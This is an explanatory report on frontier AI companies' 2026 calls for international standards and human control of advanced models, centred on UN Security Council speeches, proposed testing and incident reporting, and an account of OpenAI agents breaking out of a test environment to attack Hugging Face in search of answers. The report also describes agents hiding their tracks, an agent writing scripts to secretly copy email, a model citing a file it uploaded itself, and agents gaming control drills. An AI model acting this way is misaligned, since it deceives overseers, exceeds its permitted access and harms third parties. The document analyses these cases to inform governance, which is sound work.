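# Frontier AI companies' proposals for international governance and human control of advanced models

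## The companies, the forums and the events behind the proposals

A few companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and in 2026 the heads of several of them asked governments to help keep those models under human control. They made the request at a G7 summit in France in June, in essays and company posts over the summer, and in the United Nations Security Council in September. Their proposals include shared methods of testing models, outside inspectors, an international forum and slower development. A company could carry out some of these alone immediately, but others would require agreement between rival companies or rival governments.

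Most of the proposals come from three companies. Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei co-founded and runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Demis Hassabis, a Nobel laureate, heads Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models and grew out of a start-up that Google bought in 2014.

Meta, which owns Facebook, became known in AI for its Llama models, which anyone can download. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers store and share open models and datasets. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, appeared before the Security Council two months after OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face.

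### Terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A rule for "frontier models" therefore covers different systems each year unless it defines the term by a fixed measure.

*Alignment* means getting a model to pursue what its developers and users intend. This is hard because developers train a model, in part by rewarding good results, instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and the model can learn to earn the reward in ways nobody wanted. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told the Security Council in September 2025 that nobody yet knew how to reliably align and control the most advanced existing systems, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

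*Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. If a model misbehaves and its operator switches it off at once, alignment has failed but control has not. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025, emphasises the second condition. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* summarises the panel's definition as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. People also use the term more loosely for any episode in which an agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out many steps by itself) gets outside its limits and is hard to contain. In 2025, Bengio meant the much larger case of AI operating irreversibly outside anyone's control. An executive who warns of "loss of control" could mean any of these.

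*Recursive self-improvement*, or RSI, is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI. It comes in degrees, from people still choosing the questions and checking the results to "full" RSI, which would involve no humans. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that RSI was starting to happen across the industry and, if unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems it produced.

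An *AI safety institute* is a government body that tests advanced models and develops methods for testing them. Britain set one up in 2023 and the United States followed. Both governments have since renamed their institutes, but the generic term is still used.

### What binds whom

A chief executive's call for "global rules" or "global standards" can refer to any of four quite different instruments, and which one is adopted matters a great deal.

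A technical standard is an agreed way to measure, test or report something. For an AI model, it might specify which test to run, how many times to run it, and what to record. A developer faces no penalty for ignoring a standard unless a law or contract requires compliance.

A national law binds the people and companies within a state's jurisdiction, and breaking it can lead to regulatory action, fines or a court case. In June 2026, for example, the Trump administration cited national security in barring all non-Americans from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. Chan (2026) reported in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* that Anthropic complied by suspending the models for every customer. Because Anthropic is an American company, one government's order cut off users around the world. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued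 OpenAI over its handling of autonomous agents.

A treaty binds the states that ratify it but does not normally bind companies directly. OpenAI, for example, would have duties under an AI treaty only once the United States had joined it and put its terms into American law. If a state violates a treaty, the other parties can protest, retaliate or turn to the treaty's inspectors or court, though treaties often provide for neither.

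A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company makes in public. Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, described two sets of them to the Security Council in December 2024, according to the United Nations transcript. The first consisted of pledges that the US government had obtained from leading American companies, including one to build tools that mark AI-generated content. The second was a G7 code of conduct that extended those pledges to developers elsewhere. A company that abandons such a promise does some damage to its reputation, but it faces legal trouble only if existing law provides grounds for action, for example because the promise misled customers.

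### The forums

The Security Council is the UN body responsible for international peace and security. It has 15 members, of whom five (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) hold permanent seats and a veto. The Council can invite outsiders to speak under rule 39 of its provisional rules of procedure, but they have no vote, and a briefing creates no obligations. The Council would have to adopt a resolution to bind states, which takes nine votes and no veto, so either the United States or China could block any measure on AI by itself.

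A briefing can put a subject on the agenda. Before the September 2026 meeting, a European diplomat told Reuters that the main aim was to draw attention to the practical risks of AI getting out of control, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. The diplomat said these risks fell squarely within the Council's mandate.

The other forums produce no binding law either. The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and have a different host each time. The G7 is an informal group of seven rich democracies whose leaders issue statements, and the European Union also takes part.

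| Date | Forum | Who came from the companies |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Security Council, first meeting on AI; UK in the chair | Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Musk and others |
| May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Sixteen companies, which signed voluntary safety commitments |
| December 2024 | Security Council; US in the chair | Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta |
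| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and others |
| September 2025 | Security Council; Republic of Korea in the chair | Nobody: the briefers were the Secretary-General and two academics |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and others |
| June 2026 | G7 summit, Évian-les-Bains; working lunch | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Alexandr Wang of Meta, heads of smaller firms |
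| September 2026 | Security Council; France in the chair | Altman, Amodei, Delangue |

Security Council Report (2025), which follows the Council's work, counted the September 2025 session as only the third formal one on AI. No more than one company speaker appeared at any of the three, and the 2024 speaker, LeCun, had a very different message. He told the Council that there was no evidence of existential risk from the AI of the time, and that future superintelligent systems would "do our bidding and remain under our control". He asked governments not to let regulation hinder open-source models, which anyone may download and adapt. The industry has therefore not given the Council a consistent view, and the warnings of September 2026 came from particular companies at a particular time.

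The G7 lunch on 17 June 2026 gave the executives a more intimate audience. Exame's *No encontro do G7, Claude e ChatGPT entram na mesa dos líderes* (2026) called it the first time that the heads of the largest AI laboratories had formally joined the leaders of the major economies at the table. The official theme was the "safe, rapid and effective deployment" of AI rather than restraint. Washington had just cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models, and the Canadian and European guests were at least as worried about their dependence on American suppliers as about AI escaping human control.

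The hosts kept the press out, so the remarks here come from an Axios report reprinted in Ya Libnan's *New global order* (2026). Altman asked for an international forum to set accepted standards for testing models. Hassabis wanted a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. Amodei urged the democracies not to split over the rollout of advanced AI tools.

### The attack on Hugging Face

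Less than four weeks after that lunch, OpenAI lost track of some of its own agents.

In July 2026 OpenAI was running internal tests of several models' cybersecurity skills, with reduced safeguards and in an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents communicated through unauthorised channels, gained access to the internet, and compromised systems at Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI traced most of this to a research model for internal use only. The agents were trying to pass a test and had not been told to attack Hugging Face, but it looked like a place where the answers might be.

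The break-in ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its systems on 19 July and announced on 21 July that its models had carried out the break-in. Delangue said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

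On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack on Hugging Face, and METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups that study AI safety, published a separate investigation (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI had missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments.

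California alleges in its lawsuit that the incident involved roughly 700 agents and 17,600 hostile actions over two and a half days, and that Hugging Face's security team then spent two weeks cleaning up. OpenAI rejects the accusations as the state has framed them, according to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, which also reported these figures.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said at a conference in November that this was a loss of control. The first half of the definition clearly fits, since the agents did things that no one at OpenAI intended. The second half is harder to judge. OpenAI's staff began stopping the test runs once they saw what was happening, but that alert came eight days after the break-in began, and until then nobody at the company was in a position to stop anything. OpenAI's main failure was that it did not notice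 the break-in sooner; the agents did not resist being shut off.

### Other incidents

Anthropic also had incidents during its cybersecurity evaluations. Amodei described these and others in the industry as similar to OpenAI's but less severe, and argued that every frontier company should act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it.

Several counts of such events exist, but they cannot be combined into a single figure. A METR report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and in some of them the agents actively tried to cover their tracks, according to The Decoder. Manifold Security, a company that sells protection against such incidents, listed 59 publicly reported cases between July 2025 and September 2026. California alleges that OpenAI alone admitted to at least 80 cases of agents exceeding their limits. These counts use different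 definitions and sources, and a company that looks harder will find more. They are enough to establish that what happened in July was not a freak event, but not to show how fast the problem is growing.

Manifold's list is more useful on disclosure. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reported that the median company took 70 days from the first harmful action to tell the public, and that only 24% of the incidents came with a full explanation of the root cause. OpenAI was quick by comparison in July, taking ten days if one counts from the break-in and not from the earlier warning signs.

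OpenAI further disclosed on 18 November that an agent had written scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The company suspected this was a side effect of training meant to make models resist malicious instructions, but was not sure.

One false alarm followed disruptions in November at Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin passed on a contact's theory that superintelligent AI might be to blame, but investigators found ordinary faults, including a router installation and a software bug, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

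### How the companies' position moved

The companies were interested in international standards before the July attack. Altman and Hassabis had asked for them in June. After the attack, the companies became more willing to discuss the speed of AI development.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. It wrote that its safeguards had to stay ahead of the risks from more capable systems, and that this included "pacing capabilities when needed". It also delayed some of its own training runs. Amodei went further, concluding by September 2026 that developers must slow the growth of capabilities. He had seen little sense in the pause that campaigners called for in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents and there was little to learn from them about the dangers of later ones. His reasons for now wanting a slowdown were the attack on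 Hugging Face and AI's growing part in building its successors, which he thought had drastically sped up progress since about the summer.

Amodei concedes that the attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same inclinations could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. July's events support only part of his case. They showed that agents can coordinate and attack outsiders without instructions to do so, but how quickly their abilities will grow is a forecast that one incident cannot confirm or rule out.

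In September, the UN's scientific panel concluded more narrowly that the incident offered no assurance that people can keep such systems reliably under control. Delangue, whose company was the victim, drew a different lesson. He told the Council that the greatest danger was unequal access to powerful AI, between attackers and defenders and between big companies and everyone else, rather than powerful AI itself, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»* reported.

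## What the executives mean by human control

On 23 September 2026, Altman and Amodei both warned the Security Council that people could lose control of AI. They meant overlapping but different things by this, and Altman used the idea in several ways in his speech.

### Altman's speech

Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026) reports that the Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Bengio spoke first and called on governments to license frontier AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). Altman spoke next and largely agreed with Bengio, but saw two main dangers instead of Bengio's three.

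One of Sam Altman's concerns was that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (quoted in Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026*, 2026). According to *OpenAI CEO 奥尔特曼联合国演讲*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, he meant that AI could advance so fast that people can neither keep up nor step in when they need to. He asked for great caution about recursive self-improvement in particular, because progress could speed up sharply if AI takes over more of the work of developing AI.

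The other danger Altman described was power in too few hands. He said that no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models "to impose their worldview on everyone else". Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026) adds his warning that anyone who claims to be the only trustworthy steward of AI could use that belief "to justify almost anything else". He wanted OpenAI to reject this reasoning even where the company would benefit from it.

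Sam Altman's commitments were mostly general. According to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), he said OpenAI had slowed down unilaterally before and would do so again, and he denied that competition left it no choice. He offered three principles: people should stay at the centre of decisions, the gains from science and growth should go to people, and the technology should increase what each person can do. He also said OpenAI should not try to steer human judgement or values. According to Mediafax's *Sam Altman avertizează la ONU asupra riscurilor AI*, he wanted alignment and safety techniques to advance at least as fast as the models' capabilities.

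Altman's most demanding statement was that developers should hold off training a model unless they can make an "extremely strong case" that people can keep it under control, in the wording of EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control*. He also said that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%.

These two statements are hard to reconcile. Nobody can show that a new frontier model carries no catastrophic risk, so applying the second literally would end frontier training, which Altman was not asking for. An "extremely strong case" must therefore allow some risk, presumably less than 0.1%, and nobody has a method that can measure such a risk that precisely. The percentages he mentioned are people's personal estimates. As reported, Altman also did not say who would decide whether a company's case was strong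 enough.

His requests to governments were more concrete:

- National and international standards for frontier AI should complement each other, with each government deciding how to bring them into its own law.
- The standards should measure capabilities, assess risks, establish whether safeguards suffice and keep human oversight meaningful as systems become more autonomous.
- Countries should share common standards, so that they can compare evidence and verify compliance.
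- There should be protocols for classifying incidents and reporting them quickly and accurately, so that the world learns from failures before they become disasters.
- Governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts should have secure channels for sharing new vulnerabilities and threats.
- The standards should not lock in today's leading companies or favour one business model, and they should work for developers of both open and closed models.
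- Governments accountable to their people should shape the most important decisions, through democratic processes.

In the Council, Altman described slowing down as something OpenAI does by itself. In its policy text from the same month, OpenAI goes further and promises to advocate for compatible international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop".

### Amodei's speech

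Amodei, speaking by video, began with the pace of progress. Four years earlier, he said, AI could barely write a line of code or solve a simple high-school maths problem. Now it wrote most of the code at Anthropic and was solving famous unsolved problems. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, he forecast that another year or two of this trend, perhaps less, would produce what he calls a "country of geniuses" in data centres.

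He warned that people could misuse AI, for example to make biological weapons, and that developers could lose control of it. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes him describing the loss of control as "model capabilities accelerating beyond developers' ability to control them". He considered both dangers serious enough to concern the Security Council, not only ministries of economy or technology, and called AI the most important global security issue today.

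Anthropic's commitment, he said, was to "slow down as much as necessary" so that each technology it releases is actually safe. More powerful models would need stricter safety standards, according to The Journal's *We will slow down as much as necessary*. But he argued that the problem was bigger than any one company, and he asked governments for four things, which Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) sets out:

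- Countries should agree to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons.
- They should adopt common standards for testing models, covering the risks of both misuse and loss of control.
- They should build stronger systems of evaluation and verification.
- They should set up international mechanisms for reporting serious safety incidents.

Altman and Amodei both asked for common tests, a way to verify compliance, and incident reporting. Both named loss of control as a main danger, but Altman's other main danger was concentrated power, while Amodei's was misuse. Yeni Şafak reported that both warned against domination by a single company or country, but it quotes only Altman saying so. Amodei said that no leader, company or nation could manage AI alone, which is a claim about their ability.

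Their promises also apply at different stages. Amodei spoke of the technology that Anthropic releases, while Altman's rule applies before a company trains a model. The difference matters because OpenAI traced most of the July attack on Hugging Face to a research model for internal use. Read literally, a promise about releases would not have covered that model.

### Four senses of human control

At least four ideas run through these statements. They need separate names, because a company can achieve one and fail at another.

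*Operator control* means that the people who run a given model can monitor, correct and stop it. Amodei's phrase about developers' ability to control their models and Altman's "extremely strong case" both concern operator control. The definition of loss of control in the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes the absence of this kind of control.

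*Research participation* means that people stay involved as AI builds AI. Altman's caution about recursive self-improvement suggests this meaning, as does an essay he wrote in June with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. According to EconoTimes, they argued that people should keep a role in steering AI and settling competing priorities, and that human judgement would still be necessary as the technology develops.

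*Collective steering* is the broadest sense of human control, in which humanity as a whole still decides where it is going. Altman was talking about this when he spoke of losing "the future", not about whether an engineer can switch off a particular model. Humanity could lose this control even if every model had a working off switch, because people might depend on AI so much that nobody dares to use it.

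*Non-domination* means that no single person, company or country uses AI to rule the rest. The threat here comes from other people, and an AI system that works perfectly can make it worse.

### Four test cases

A company could own a model that does exactly what the company asks, hides nothing and stops on command, and use it to take over one industry after another and then force governments to do what it wants. The company would have complete operator control, and its researchers might also choose and check every step of its AI research. Humans would still be in charge of the future, but very few of them, so non-domination and collective steering would be gone.

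This case also shows that two of the aims conflict. The better a company controls its model, the more useful the model is for dominating others. Conversely, a model that anyone can download spreads power more widely, which is part of Delangue's case for open models, but nobody can switch off all the copies.

A system could be well aligned but impossible for anyone to understand. It might run a country's power grid and advise on its medicines, always as its users would wish, by reasoning that no human can follow. Its operators would keep some control because they could still turn it off. But monitoring would be of little use if nobody could tell good decisions from bad ones, and operators would struggle to correct mistakes they couldn't recognise. Altman listed decisions that people can no longer understand among the dangers of AI, so he would presumably object to this system even if its results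 were good.

Patients are usually wise to accept treatments they don't understand, because other doctors do understand them and can object. No one can give a second opinion on an AI system that no one understands, and the only evidence that it is well aligned is that it has behaved well so far. People would be getting a future they like without having chosen it, and they couldn't know if that was about to change.

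The least hypothetical case is a group of agents pursuing a goal nobody set. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reports that in July, agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym used stolen or compromised credentials to look for the answers. The example fits only partly, because nobody set the goal of breaking into another company, but OpenAI did set the goal of passing the test.

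The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives two readings of the episode. The immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were missing. The panel's graver concern is that today's training methods can produce agents that form their own goals, break safety rules they understand and hide that they have done so. On either reading, operator control failed. Research participation held, because the test was part of a human-run programme. Strangely, non-domination held too. If such agents took over the entire internet, as Amodei fears, a rule against domination by people would not apply, because no person, company or country would be using AI to rule the rest.

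The last case is a laboratory where reviewers sign off on every experiment and new training method, but the AI's work has become too advanced for them to evaluate. They approve it because the last fifty approvals turned out fine, which makes their role a formality. They may still have operator control over the model they are using today, but nobody has really checked how its successor will be trained, so they could lose operator control with that next model.

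Some of the executives' statements to the Council suggest that this laboratory is not far off. Anthropic's model writes most of the company's code. Altman cited OpenAI's claim that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, though nobody had independently verified the result at the time. Mathematical results are also easier to verify than new training methods. Experts with enough time can check a proof line by line, but a new training method comes with no proof that the resulting model will accept correction.

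| Case | Operator control | Research participation | Collective steering | Non-domination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient model that serves one firm's dominance | Holds | Can hold | Fails | Fails |
| Well-aligned system that no one can understand | Partly: people can stop it but not usefully monitor or correct it | Fails if the system does AI research; otherwise unaffected | Fails, even with good results | Depends on who commands it |
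| Agents that pursue a goal nobody set | Fails | Can hold | Fails if the agents become too strong to stop | Holds |
| Researchers who approve work they cannot follow | May hold now; doubtful for the next model | In form only | Weakens with each generation | Depends on who runs the laboratory |

Collective steering is the only one of the four that fails or comes under threat in every case, so it best describes what people are afraid of losing. But it is also the hardest to turn into a rule.

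### The older usage: control over the use of force

Before 2026, "human control" in the Security Council usually referred to weapons. In September 2025, for example, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to ensure "human control over the use of force" and said that humans must always keep authority over life-and-death decisions, according to the UN transcript. He repeated his call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control, and wanted a legally binding instrument by 2026. He added that until states eliminate nuclear weapons, any decision to use them must rest with humans.

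The human control Guterres asked for resembles operator control, but one can exist without the other. Officers might be able to watch, correct and ground an armed drone at any moment while it selects and fires at its own targets. They would have operator control but not what Guterres asked for, because no human would decide on each use of force. Conversely, an officer might approve every strike on the advice of a system he has no means of questioning. A human would formally have made each decision, much as in the laboratory where reviewers approve what they cannot follow. Guterres may have had this in mind when he asked for human "judgement" as well as control.

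In the older, military usage, human control is first a question of who should decide, and people largely assume that the weapon will follow commands. The executives' main worry is that an AI system won't. The military usage is also much easier to apply, because a lawyer can point to a specific strike and ask who authorised it. An AI agent takes a long series of small, mostly harmless steps, and there may be no single step that obviously needs human approval. California's figures for the July attack work out at one hostile action about every twelve seconds, day and night. Approving each action would not work at that speed, so control has to come from limits on what the agents can reach and from monitoring that can shut them down.

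The two usages also differ in their legal basis. Guterres could appeal to the UN Charter and to international law on the conduct of war, which already bind states. Altman and Amodei had no comparable body of law for frontier models, and apart from Amodei's proposed ban on AI-made biological weapons, they mostly asked for standards, verification and reporting. By September 2026, Guterres himself was using broader language, much closer to collective steering than to control of a weapon. He told the General Assembly that humanity must shape AI and called for a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight", The Journal reported.

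### Is the phrase too loose to bind anyone?

There is a good case that "human control" is too vague to commit a company to anything in particular. A company accused of losing human control can reply in whichever sense suits it: its model stops on command, its researchers sign off every experiment, or it supports democracy. The commitments that go with the phrase are equally vague, because terms such as "as much as necessary" and "extremely strong" let the company decide what is enough. The leaders of rival powers and the heads of rival companies can all endorse the phrase without changing anything they do. The day after the briefing, Xi Jinping told Donald Trump that their two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, Hürriyet Daily News reported.

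But plenty of useful law has grown out of vague aims. In a set of policy recommendations, OpenAI compares standards for AI with building codes and fire standards. The comparison is helpful, though living up to it would take more than the companies have so far offered. A building code turns the general aim of a safe house into requirements an inspector can check, such as how wide the exits must be and how long a wall must withstand fire. "Human control" could bind a company if someone wrote similar requirements for it.

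Operator control is the sense that best lends itself to this. A regulator could require a developer to do three things under test:

- halt every running copy of a model within a set number of minutes in an unannounced drill, including copies outside the company's own computers;
- detect a set share of the forbidden actions that testers plant among a model's ordinary work, within a set time;
- show that after retraining a model no longer does what the testers objected to, even in situations that are new to it.

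OpenAI already supports something like the second test in principle. In the same recommendations, it suggests that the leading laboratories could agree on standards for "AI control evaluations", which test whether safeguards hold when a model tries to get round them. A duty of this sort would have had consequences in July, because the eight days OpenAI took to notice the break-in would have exceeded any sensible time limit.

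Such tests would need to assess control specifically, because a company can have excellent protection against outside hackers and still be unable to contain its own agents. In November OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral Systems would join an internal security sprint to look for weaknesses in its defences. EconoTimes pointed out that OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether the sprint would assess a model's ability to remain under human control.

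Even a well-designed duty would have two weaknesses. First, a model may recognise the drill. The UN panel leaves open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand and plan around them, and an agent that can do that may also behave well only during the drill. Passing would be decent evidence of control over current models, but weaker evidence for more capable ones.

The second weakness is timing. Altman's rule applies before training, when there is no model to test, so the developer would have to argue from earlier models and then pause at intervals during training to check whether the argument still held. Amodei's commitment applies once the model exists, which makes it easier to measure, but that is too late for systems that a company uses only internally. A regulator would probably need checks before and during a large training run, before internal use and before release.

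Human participation in research is harder to measure, but an outside assessor could test whether reviewers understand what they approve by planting serious errors in AI-made research and counting how many they catch. If they missed most of the errors, the company could hardly claim that people still had a meaningful part in the process. Requiring a named person to approve each important step would show less, because the overwhelmed reviewers already meet that requirement.

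I see no comparable test for the other two senses.

Competition authorities can measure a company's market share or computing capacity, but they cannot tell from either figure whether the company is imposing a worldview on anyone. No single company could deliver collective steering, even if the law required it, because it depends on governments and on institutions that mostly do not exist yet. A regulator also could not enforce Altman's statement that "people should always be in control of the future", though few would disagree with it. He posted it on X in November, according to an ANI report relayed by EconoTimes.

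## National and international standards that fit together

Altman's requests to the Security Council came from a longer plan, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which OpenAI had published two days earlier, on 21 September 2026. The plan proposes that governments measure frontier models and classify their failures in the same way, while each keeps its own laws. OpenAI and Anthropic only partly agree on the national laws that would give such standards force.

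### The mechanism

OpenAI gives three reasons why separate national rules will not be enough, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Countries that test and report in different ways cannot easily compare their findings. Countries also face a collective action problem, because a country that restrains its developers alone bears the burden of its caution while the others share the benefit. Only a few countries have the expertise to build or judge a frontier model.

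OpenAI wants existing institutions to write the standards. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) lists the AI safety institutes the company would build on, in Australia, Canada, Germany, France, Kenya, Japan, Korea, Singapore, India and the UK. The standards work would go through their American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, and national industry bodies.

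OpenAI uses "complementary" to describe technical standards that countries can share without giving up national authority, and the company cites aviation and financial stability as fields where this already happens. For example, if the institutes agreed on a way to measure how well a model can break into computer systems, one government could write the test into law and fine developers who skip it. Another could require a result from any company that sells AI to its ministries, and a third could leave the test voluntary. All three could still understand one another's results.

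The two precedents differ in their legal basis. Aviation standards rest on a treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, which requires a state to notify the others when its rules depart from the common standard. The international standards for bank capital have no legal force until national regulators adopt them. OpenAI's plan is much closer to banking. Its standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements for AI models", in a passage Constantin quotes.

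OpenAI rules out only a licence that would follow from the standards alone, so a government could still create one and use the shared tests to decide who gets it. But Bengio asked for licences at the same Council meeting, so his position does differ from OpenAI's.

The standards would apply to frontier models, which the institutes would identify with capability benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks that show what a model can do). A benchmark stays useful longer than a limit on computing power or spending, because more efficient methods can produce equally capable models below the limit. But someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rules apply to it.

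### What the institutes would measure

OpenAI wants "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" and agreed minimum levels of rigour for safeguards, as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. For ordinary capabilities, this mostly means agreeing on test details, such as which tools the model may use and how many attempts it gets. Two institutes that choose differently can reach different conclusions about the same model.

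Progress towards recursive self-improvement is much harder to measure. OpenAI wants a standard for that progress and for how much autonomous research takes place inside a company, but neither has an accepted unit. The share of code that AI writes would be a poor measure. A company that lets AI choose its experiments but has people write the code would have given up more control than one that does the reverse, yet it would report a lower share.

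In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, uses a different measure, task length. He writes that agents can now do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days, and calls this evidence of the direction of travel but not yet recursive self-improvement. Task length shows how difficult the work is, but not how closely people supervise it. A workable standard would probably also need to record how long agents work before a person checks the results, and how many of those results go into the next model without review. Outsiders cannot determine either from a finished model, so the figures would depend on the company's honesty or on evaluators inside it.

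A further standard would cover human oversight, including which automated research processes should trigger an immediate human review. Two obvious triggers would be an agent changing the software that monitors it and an agent altering how a successor model earns rewards in training. Auditors can check rules like these by using a log to see whether the event happened and when somebody looked at it, but they would learn less about whether that person understood what they saw.

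### Reporting incidents across borders

OpenAI's third proposed standard would set common severity levels and reporting thresholds for incidents, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. In *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (Curi, 2026), an OpenAI official said the standards should cover incidents in pre-deployment tests as well as in the real world. A reporting rule that applied only to products on the market would not have covered the July attack on Hugging Face.

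European lawyers are already arguing over wording like this. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that relying only on the Act's definition for AI *systems* could defeat the purpose of the reporting duty, and argues for interpreting the duty according to the law's aims. That may well be right, but a company that must decide quickly whether to report an event needs a clearer rule.

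The US government published its own definitions on 16 October, in voluntary guidance from its standards institute, its cybersecurity agency and the National Security Agency. The guidance uses the Trump administration's preferred term, "super intelligence" or SI. An "SI control incident" happens when agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight their operator has imposed, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. A "near-miss" is an event that stops short of this but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

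The American definition of a control incident depends on the word "uninstructed". If a criminal hides a command in an email and the agent obeys it, the definition treats the agent as instructed, so this is not primarily a control incident. That makes sense for researchers who want to know when models depart from their orders by themselves, but less so for a hospital that has lost its patient records. A country that classifies incidents by harm and one that classifies them by cause could file very different reports on the same event.

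Severity raises the same difficulty. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing cases of misalignment, together with six incidents it had not previously reported. *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, in The Indian Express, dates one of them to October 2025, when OpenAI was testing how well a model could cite public data. The model could not find what it needed, so it uploaded a file to a hosting service and later tried to cite that file as its source. Nobody was harmed, so a scale based on damage would rank the case near the bottom, while one based on deception would rank it much higher. An international form should record cause, damage and the model's behaviour separately, so that each country can sort the reports in its own way.

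The reporting threshold is also a compromise, between overwhelming the institutes with trivial reports and leaving out near-misses that could have warned them. American experience with computer security isn't encouraging. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and that four years later the country still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

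Amodei's requests to the Council for common tests and incident reports overlap with most of this. But OpenAI's paper concentrates on recursive self-improvement, while Amodei wanted the tests to cover misuse as well as loss of control. If a terrorist got a model to help design a pathogen, the American definition of a control incident would not apply, because the model would have done what its user told it to do. Other countries would still urgently need to know, and Amodei's version would presumably include such a case.

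The secure channels Altman asked for would work differently from incident reports, because a government may want to warn a power company about a weakness long before it tells the public. The United States and China have agreed on a separate channel between them for AI incidents.

### Risk assessments, tests and the power to block

Anthropic has come to support stricter national law. In June 2025 Amodei wanted a federal transparency standard, under which developers would publish how they test their models and reduce the risks, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. By June 2026 he thought transparency was not enough. He compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and wrote that governments should block or reverse the release of models that fall short of high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government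 should block dangerous AI* (2026).

At the same time, Anthropic (2026) published a detailed framework proposing that developers test for catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to an agency with the authority to act on them. The tests would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious incidents to the agency within 15 days. OpenAI admitted to the July attack quickly enough to have met that deadline, but much of the industry would have to report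 incidents faster.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, reduces his proposals for American legislation to five principles. The first two deal with risk assessment and testing. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes them:

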